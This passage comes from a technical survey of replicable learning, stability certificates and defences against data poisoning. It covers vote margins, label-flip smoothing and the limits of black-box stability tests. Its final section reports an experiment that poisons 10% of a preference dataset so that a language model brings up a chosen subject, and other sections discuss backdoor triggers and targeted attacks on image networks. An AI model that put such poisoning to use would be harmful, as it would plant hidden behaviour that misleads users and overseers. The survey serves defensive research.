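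Learners also need shared coins to achieve the weaker guarantees. For pointwise replicability, this follows from the coin problem. For approximate replicability, Hopkins and colleagues use two inputs, each with its own biased coin, and represent each pair of biases as a point in a square. They label each point with every pair of answers that the learner returns there with probability at least 0.1. An accurate learner must give a fixed first answer on each of the left and right edges of the square, and a fixed second answer on each of the top and bottom edges. The Poincaré–Miranda theorem from topology then implies that some point is labeled with two opposite pairs of answers, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1). With the biases at that point, two runs disagree on both inputs with probability at least 2%. So for any class with d of at least 2, no accurate learner without shared coins can produce two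 rules that agree on half of the inputs in 99% of cases.

### Short lists instead of one rule

If a learner can't return one rule reliably, it may still return one of a few. A learner is list replicable with length ℓ if, for every source, there is a fixed list of ℓ accurate rules that contains its output with probability close to 1. The list may depend on the source but not on the sample. Chase and colleagues prove that the shortest possible ℓ for a class is exactly 1/g. Global stability can therefore only take the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, or 0. (At one fixed accuracy, the equality holds only if the permitted error may change by a factor of three, as *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) shows.)

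A class has a finite list exactly when L is finite, but the length of the list can be very different from L. Thresholds on 2^L points have a list of length 2 for every L ≥ 2. The known upper bound for all classes is 2^O(L²), and no list can be shorter than d. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) extends this lower bound to every permitted error below one half, so accepting less accurate rules does not always shorten the list. For classes of N rules on N inputs, *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* (2026) shows that the longest list any such class requires is of order (log N)². For a million rules, that is about 190, ignoring the constant factor.

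Shorter lists also require more data. Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, study how to estimate d unknown coin biases, each to within a tolerance t. The obvious method rounds every estimate to a grid, but estimates near a corner of the grid can round to any of 2^d neighbours. Shifting the cells like bricks in a wall reduces the number that meet at a point to d + 1, and no shorter list is possible. Chen and colleagues prove that a list of this length takes about d²/t² tosses in total, compared with d/t² for ordinary estimation. With d = 10 and t = 0.05, again ignoring constants and logarithms, a list of 11 takes 40,000 tosses and a list of 1,024 takes 4,000.

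### How many shared bits are enough

The list length ℓ also determines how many random bits the two runs must share. *The Role of Randomness in Stability* proves that log₂ ℓ + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up, are enough for ρ-replicability, and that any ρ below one half requires at least log₂ ℓ. For the class of all labellings of ten points and ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 7 bits.

The construction has three steps, here for a learner with ℓ = 10, which returns some rule with probability at least 1/10:

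1. Run the learner many times on separate parts of the data and estimate how often each rule comes out.
2. Use the shared bits to pick one of 100 closely spaced cutoffs just below 1/10.
3. Return the first rule, in an order fixed beforehand, whose estimated frequency is above the cutoff.

At most about ten rules can have frequencies this high, and each can lie close to only one cutoff. With any of the other 90 or so cutoffs, the small difference between the two runs' estimates doesn't move any rule across the cutoff, so both runs return the same rule.

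On noisy data, the number of shared bits is at most a polynomial in L plus a term of order d log(1/α). *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) proves that any bound on noisy data must depend on α. If L is infinite, no number of bits is enough for any excess error below one half. The upper bound keeps the number of bits small, but its sample size grows exponentially with a polynomial in L. The known methods that use data efficiently need a number of bits that grows with the number of rules in the class.

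### Exact agreement on clean data

When some rule in a class of M rules makes no errors, an ordinary learner needs about (ln M)/α examples. In *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (February 2026), Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues showed that a replicable learner needs about (log M)^(3/2)/α for some classes. In their example, each rule marks half of each of d circles, and the inputs are uniform on the circles. They left open whether the exponent for general classes is 3/2 or 2, and conjectured that the sample size need only grow in proportion to 1/ρ.

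Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, settled both questions in October. For the hardest classes of at most M rules, with small ρ and failure probability β, the sample size is of order

( (ln M)²/ρ² + ln(1/β) )/α.

The exponent is therefore 2, and the conjecture about 1/ρ is false. The hard sources have one common input, always labelled 0, and d rare inputs with unknown labels and probabilities. Even without label noise, we can gradually change a source that labels a rare input 0 into one that labels it 1, by lowering the input's probability to zero and then raising it again with the new label. Somewhere along the way the learner has to change its prediction, and it may predict different labels from two samples drawn from a source near that point.

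Zhang's learner resembles exponential sampling. It gives a rule with C training errors the weight (1 − C/B)^k, where B = nα/2 and k is about 2 ln M, and gives no weight to a rule with B or more errors. The learner draws a random waiting time for each rule, divides it by the rule's weight, and returns the rule with the smallest result. Both runs use the same waiting times, and two samples from the same source give similar weights, so the runs usually return the same rule. The limit on errors keeps the returned rule accurate for every draw of the waiting times.

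If the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, the path through disappearing inputs is unavailable, because each input's probability is fixed. To learn the class of all labellings of d points, the learner can store the observed labels of inputs with probability at least α/(2d) and answer 0 on the others. Zhang proves that the sample size is of order (d/α) ln(d/ρ) when the distribution is known and d²/(αρ²) when it is unknown, plus ln(1/β)/α in both cases. For d = 10, α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.001, the main terms are about 1,800 and 2 billion.

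For an arbitrary class, knowing the input distribution reduces the required sample size to at most order ((1 + ln M)^(3/2)/ρ + ln(1/β))/α, which is close to what the circles require. The explicit constants are large whether or not the distribution is known. For 1,024 rules with α = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, Zhang's theorems guarantee exact agreement with at least 12.5 million examples if the distribution is unknown and 1.1 million if it is known.

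## Checking a claim that a learner is stable

Suppose a supplier states that fewer than 1% of a model's predictions change when its training data change. On a large sample, the nearest-neighbour rule fits that description if chance deletes one example, but not if an attacker replaces one. Before looking at evidence, a buyer has to settle what the claim covers:

1. How many examples change, and does chance or an opponent pick them?
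2. What can happen to an example? Some guarantees cover only changed labels, while others also cover added, deleted or replaced examples.
3. Which samples does the claim cover? A claim about every possible sample, such as uniform stability, needs a proof. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call it unsuitable as a target for statistical testing for this reason. Data can support a claim about typical samples, and a certificate can support a claim about one prediction.
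4. Do the runs before and after the change share their coins? If not, some of the changed answers come from the new seed alone. Retraining on identical data with different seeds measures that part.

The buyer should also ask for the clean error.

### The vote margin as a certificate

A certificate is a number k attached to a prediction, guaranteeing that the answer stays the same if at most k training examples change. Since k = 0 is valid for any learner, only large values are informative. Partition and vote trains one model on each block of the data, and its certificate can be computed from the vote count with no extra model runs.

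Suppose 700 models vote 500 to 200 for label 1. Each training example lies in one block, so altering it can change at most one vote. Each vote that switches to the other label shortens the lead by two. After 149 alterations the worst possible count is 351 to 349, and the prediction is still 1. The 150th alteration can produce a tie, so the certificate is 149, or 150 if ties go to label 1.

A lead of m votes over the runner-up survives m/2 alterations if the winner wins ties and (m − 1)/2 if it loses them, rounded down in both cases. For example, if three labels receive 400, 250 and 50 votes and the winner loses ties, the certificate is 74 alterations. If the learner assigns examples to blocks by a hash, one replacement can change two votes, so the 500 to 200 vote survives only 74 replacements.

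The certificate is valid even if someone has already tampered with the data. If the training set differs from the clean one in at most 149 places, a model trained on the clean set would have given the same answer, because the certificate covers every dataset within 149 changes of the training set.

Certificates also give an estimate of λ, the probability that the worst alteration changes a prediction. Suppose 1,700 of 2,000 random test points have a certificate of at least 100. An attacker with 100 alterations can then change at most about 15% of predictions, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points from the choice of test points. This figure comes from one training set, but λ is an average over training sets, so a careful tester repeats the count on a few others.

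*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) computed vote certificates for neural networks. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, at least half of the test images had certificates against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, at least half had certificates against nine. A certificate against 500 insertions requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, and therefore at least 1,000 models trained on at most 60 images each. Sixty images are enough to learn digits roughly, but photographs need far larger blocks, which leaves fewer votes.

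*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that if its conjecture is true, partition and vote with the most data-efficient training method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room for improvement. The certificate also covers backdoors, because the models vote on the input with the trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger alone must not fool a model trained on clean data.

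### Certificates against changed labels

If an attacker can change labels but not inputs, other certificates are available. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced an early one. Their learner considers what would happen if each training label flipped independently with probability q before training. It outputs the answer that is more probable under this noise, and p is the probability of that answer. An attacker who changes r labels has little effect, because the noise would often have produced the same labels anyway. The answer stays the same as long as

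r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / ( 2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q) ).

With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the certificate is 19 flips. More noise gives a larger certificate for the same p, but it also makes the labels less useful, which lowers p. To certify 100 flips, the less probable answer must have a probability below about 2 in 100 million at q = 0.4, and below 1 in 10^153 at q = 0.1. Nobody can verify probabilities this small by retraining on noisy labels, since even checking the limit at q = 0.4 would take more than 100 million runs.

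Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier, fitted by least squares to features that do not depend on the labels. Its output at a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a standard inequality bounds p without sampling, and the resulting certificate holds with certainty.

Certified accuracy is the share of test points that the learner gets right with a prediction certified against a given number of label flips. On CIFAR-10 it was 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, at most 23 flips were enough to reverse more than 99% of an undefended network's answers, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. On the digits 1 and 7, smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5%. A useful baseline for certified accuracy is a constant answer, which scores 50% on two equally common classes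 at any number of flips.

The 175 label flips and the nine insertions on CIFAR-10 are not comparable, because an inserted image can have any content, while a flip changes only the label of an existing image.

Least squares also allows an exact certificate, which gives the true number of label flips a prediction survives rather than a lower bound. Suppose the output is 0.80 and the learner answers 1 when the output is at least 0.50. Each flip moves the output by that label's weight, so the most damaging attack starts with the flips that lower the output most. If the most damaging flips lower it by 0.01 each, the answer survives exactly 30 flips.

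*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives exact certificates for neural networks, using the fact that an infinitely wide network behaves like a regression with features fixed in advance. Earlier exact certificates for networks were practical only for a few hundred training examples, but this method can handle MNIST and CIFAR-10.

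They then use these certificates to improve the vote margin. The ordinary margin is computed as if one altered label were enough to change a model's vote. Suppose that each of the 500 models on the winning side needs at least four flips in its own block. The attacker has to change the votes of 150 models to force a tie, which now takes at least 600 flips, so the certificate rises from 149 to 599. When some models need more flips than others, the attacker starts with the models that need the fewest. With more than two labels, the calculation is a knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly.

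On CIFAR-10, ten individually certified models withstood up to 26.5% more label flips at the median test image than 1,000 models with the ordinary margin. Each of the ten learns from the labels of 5,000 images instead of 50, so certified stability does not always require tiny blocks. The exact calculation applies only to infinitely wide networks, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a looser bound from earlier work for networks of ordinary width.

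### Unchanged answers and correct answers

All the certificates so far guarantee that a prediction would not change, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, writes of a certified answer that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." That guarantee may be enough for a loan or parole decision, where the main concern is that nobody has forced the outcome by tampering, but it is not enough for someone who has to rely on the answer.

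Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, certify correctness rather than stability. Their learner outputs a label and a budget, and the label is correct as long as the attacker stayed within that budget and some rule in the class labels the clean data perfectly. A learner that always answers 0 can certify stability against any attack, but it can't give this guarantee unless "always answer 0" is the only rule in the class.

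To compute the certificate, the learner finds the fewest training errors made by any rule that answers 1 at x, and the fewest made by any rule that answers 0. Suppose these numbers are 3 and 120 on 10,000 examples. The true rule disagrees only with altered examples, so if the attacker altered at most 119, the true rule makes at most 119 errors. Every rule that answers 0 makes at least 120, so the correct answer is 1.

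Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can certify more test points, because if two rules both have few enough errors and disagree at x, either could be the true one. For thresholds on evenly spread inputs, an attacker who alters 1% of a large sample can give a wrong rule few enough errors only if it differs from the true one on at most 2% of inputs. The learner therefore can't certify the 2% of inputs on each side of the true threshold, but it can certify the remaining 96%.

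Gupta and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers, finding the minimum number of label changes that flip a prediction (120 in this example) is NP-complete. Their proof turns a graph into a training set with one example per vertex and one per edge, so that this minimum equals the smallest number of vertices that touch every edge. Finding that smallest set of vertices is a classic NP-complete problem.

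The tool takes a few minutes per test point x to compute a lower and an upper bound on the smallest number of training labels that a classifier can get wrong while giving the other answer at x. For the lower bound, it splits the training data into small parts, computes this minimum exactly for each part and adds the results. The sum is a lower bound because any classifier that gives the other answer at x makes at least the minimum number of errors in every part. For the upper bound, the tool trains one classifier that gives the other answer at x and counts the labels that this classifier gets wrong.

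On 15 data sets, the average upper bound on the number of label changes needed to change a prediction ranged from 11 of 1,404 labels for handwritten digits to 3,548 of 11,200 for loan records. In one case, changing two labels made a linear model classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The average lower bound was below one label on 11 of the 15 data sets, so it usually did not guarantee that a prediction would stay the same after even one label change. On a census data set with 80,136 examples, the lower bound was zero for most test points but above 500 for 5% of them.

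These numbers include labels that even the best linear classifier gets wrong, so a large value on noisy data is not in itself a sign of stability. They also describe the data and the model class, not a particular training method. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels behind the upper bound and retrained the classifier, its prediction flipped in 17% of cases on the digits and in nearly all cases on a set of tweets.

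Correctness certificates fail for very flexible model classes. A large neural network can fit almost any training set and still give either answer at x, so both numbers are zero. In *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, Blum and Saless solve this by making the certificate depend on how complicated the true rule is. In their example, the inputs lie on a line, and a rule's complexity is the number of times its label switches along the line. The table gives the certificate for one test point.

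| Altered examples, at most | Certified label | Condition: the true rule switches at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 8 times |
| 1 | + | 6 times |
| 3 | + | 3 times |
| 5 | + | once |
| 6 | none | |
| 7 or 8 | − | never |

A user who suspects more tampering has to assume a simpler true rule to get any guarantee. The certified label can even reverse, because with seven altered examples the true rule could be the one that always predicts −.

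### Retraining and counting

Many training methods come with no proven guarantee of stability. For these, one can alter a few training examples at random, retrain with the same random seed, and count how often the prediction changes. If the true rate of change is f, the probability of seeing no change in 300 independent trials is (1 − f)^300, which falls below 5% once f exceeds about 0.99%. So if none of the 300 trials shows a change, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. If three of the 300 predictions change, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%.

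*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the same calculation to check explanations of which input features a model relied on. It also gives the number of trials needed to estimate a rate of any size. Getting within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 trials, so confirming that changes are rare requires far fewer trials than measuring how common they are.

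Neither number limits the damage from the worst alteration. For example, if 5,090 of 10,000 coin tosses are ones, the majority vote is one. Replacing 100 random tosses with new fair tosses typically changes the number of ones by about 7. Reversing the vote takes a drop of 91, which would practically never happen by chance, so all 300 trials would give the same answer. But an attacker who changes 100 ones to zeros leaves 4,990 ones and reverses the vote every time.

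The results of the 300 trials also apply only to the sample they started from. Testing a claim about typical samples requires a fresh sample from the source for each trial. Kim and Barber study a modest claim of this kind, that deleting one training example changes the prediction at a random test point with probability at most δ. (For numerical predictions, they count only changes larger than a chosen size.) The natural test splits the available data into separate samples of size n. For each sample, it trains with and without the last example, using the same coins, and compares the two predictions at a fresh test point. With n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, supporting the claim at 95% confidence requires 299 samples without a change, or nearly three million labelled examples.

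With less data, the test barely distinguishes a stable learner from an unstable one. The table shows the chance that the test certifies a learner as stable at δ = 5%, when its chance of wrongly certifying an unstable learner is limited to 5%.

| Separate samples of size n | Learner that never changes its answer | Learner that changes its answer 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 7.6% |
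| 30 | 23% | 17% |
| 58 | 98% | 55% |

The first row covers the usual case in practice, where a company trains on all the data it has. A perfectly stable learner passes the test 5.3% of the time there, barely more often than an unstable learner is allowed to pass.

### What black-box tests cannot establish

Kim and Barber prove that, when inputs and labels can take infinitely many values, a test cannot beat the figures in the table by resampling the same data or training on simulated data, however often it retrains the learner. Their theorem covers every test that can run the learner but not inspect its code, and that keeps its rate of false certificates below the chosen level for all learners and data sources.

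The proof alters a stable learner so that it malfunctions whenever one particular value appears in the training data. If that value is rare enough, the test will almost certainly never encounter it, so the altered learner will behave exactly like the original during the test. The value can still appear in samples of size n often enough to make the altered learner unstable. A test that seldom certifies the altered learner as stable must therefore seldom certify the original. Knowing that the learner returns only simple models, such as linear ones, hardly helps, because the malfunction is in the training procedure.

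*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the theorem to data with finitely many possible values and to tests with limited computation. If there are few possible values, a test can try all of them, and this exhaustive search is essentially the only way to make up for missing data. With yes-or-no labels, a test can easily try both labels, but there are usually too many possible inputs to try. Unlabelled inputs then count towards the data, although it is not known whether any test can make full use of them.

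Computation also limits what a test can certify. A randomized learner might malfunction for only a small share of seeds, so a test has to try many. With δ = 5% and a 5% false-certificate rate, a test limited to 20 full training runs certifies even a perfectly stable learner at most 14% of the time, however much data it has.

These limits apply to deleting one example chosen without regard to the test point, which is a far weaker threat than an attacker who alters many examples. Retraining therefore cannot support a claim that a black-box learner trained on n examples is stable on its data source if only about n examples are available. It can support a claim about one particular sample, or about the same learner trained on far fewer examples. The test is unnecessary for methods that we can analyse mathematically, such as nearest-neighbour rules with many neighbours and ridge regression (least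 squares with a penalty on large weights).

### Which predictions of a neural network flip

A successful attack gives a lower bound on λ, complementing the upper bound from a certificate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how much attack success varies between test points. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, with a published attack controlling 1% of the training images but leaving labels unchanged. They targeted 100 test images of planes, pairing each with all nine wrong classes, and trained the network from eight random starting points for each pair.

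The network gave the attacker's chosen label in 79% of runs. The attack succeeded every time in 59% of the 900 pairs and less than 40% of the time in 17% of them. Therefore, λ at η = 0.01 is probably around 0.8 or higher for this network and these images.

Xu and colleagues then tried to predict which images were vulnerable without running any attack. Their main score is the share of correct predictions an image receives over 100 clean training runs, checked after each of 40 passes through the data. They attacked the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring images in every class, using 72,000 runs in all. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on high-scoring images and 94% on low-scoring ones. The model's confidence at the end of training could not replace this score. In one comparison, images with an average final confidence of 0.9999 flipped in 91% of runs, while images with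 0.9985 flipped in 47%.

The score is more useful when the attacker controls less data. For dogs, when the attacker controlled 1% of the data, the attack success rate was 96% for high-scoring images and 99% for low-scoring ones. At 0.1%, or 50 images, the rates were 26% and 66%.

The score separates extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. On 200 random images from one class, its correlation with the success of the main attack was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for a second attack. It failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. In one test there, the attack succeeded on 25% of low-scoring images and 66% of high-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class. The lowest scores are also hard to interpret, because an attack counts as successful whenever the network outputs the chosen label. One photograph of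 a car scored 0.03, meaning clean models almost always misclassified it, so some of the successful attacks on it may not have changed the prediction.

The same scores give a rough idea of how much answers depend on the seed. Over the 100 clean runs, one car received the correct label in 99.9% of the checks and another in 68%. Some of the checks came early in training, so finished models probably disagree less than this about the second car.

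Another score, which uses only the weights of one trained model, is the size of the smallest single training step that would make the model give a particular wrong answer. For eight of the ten classes (all but horses and cats), this step was smaller on average for the wrong label that the attack produced most easily than for the one it produced least easily.

A language model can be much harder to manipulate than its certificate guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 copies of a model with about a billion parameters, each tuned on its own part of a human preference dataset, vote on every word. An attack altered 10% of the dataset to make the model bring up a chosen subject. With Trump as the subject, it succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against the vote. Even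 a unanimous vote of 20 models certifies a word against at most ten altered examples, far fewer than the attack used. The experiment tested only one method of attack, and a better one might succeed more often.
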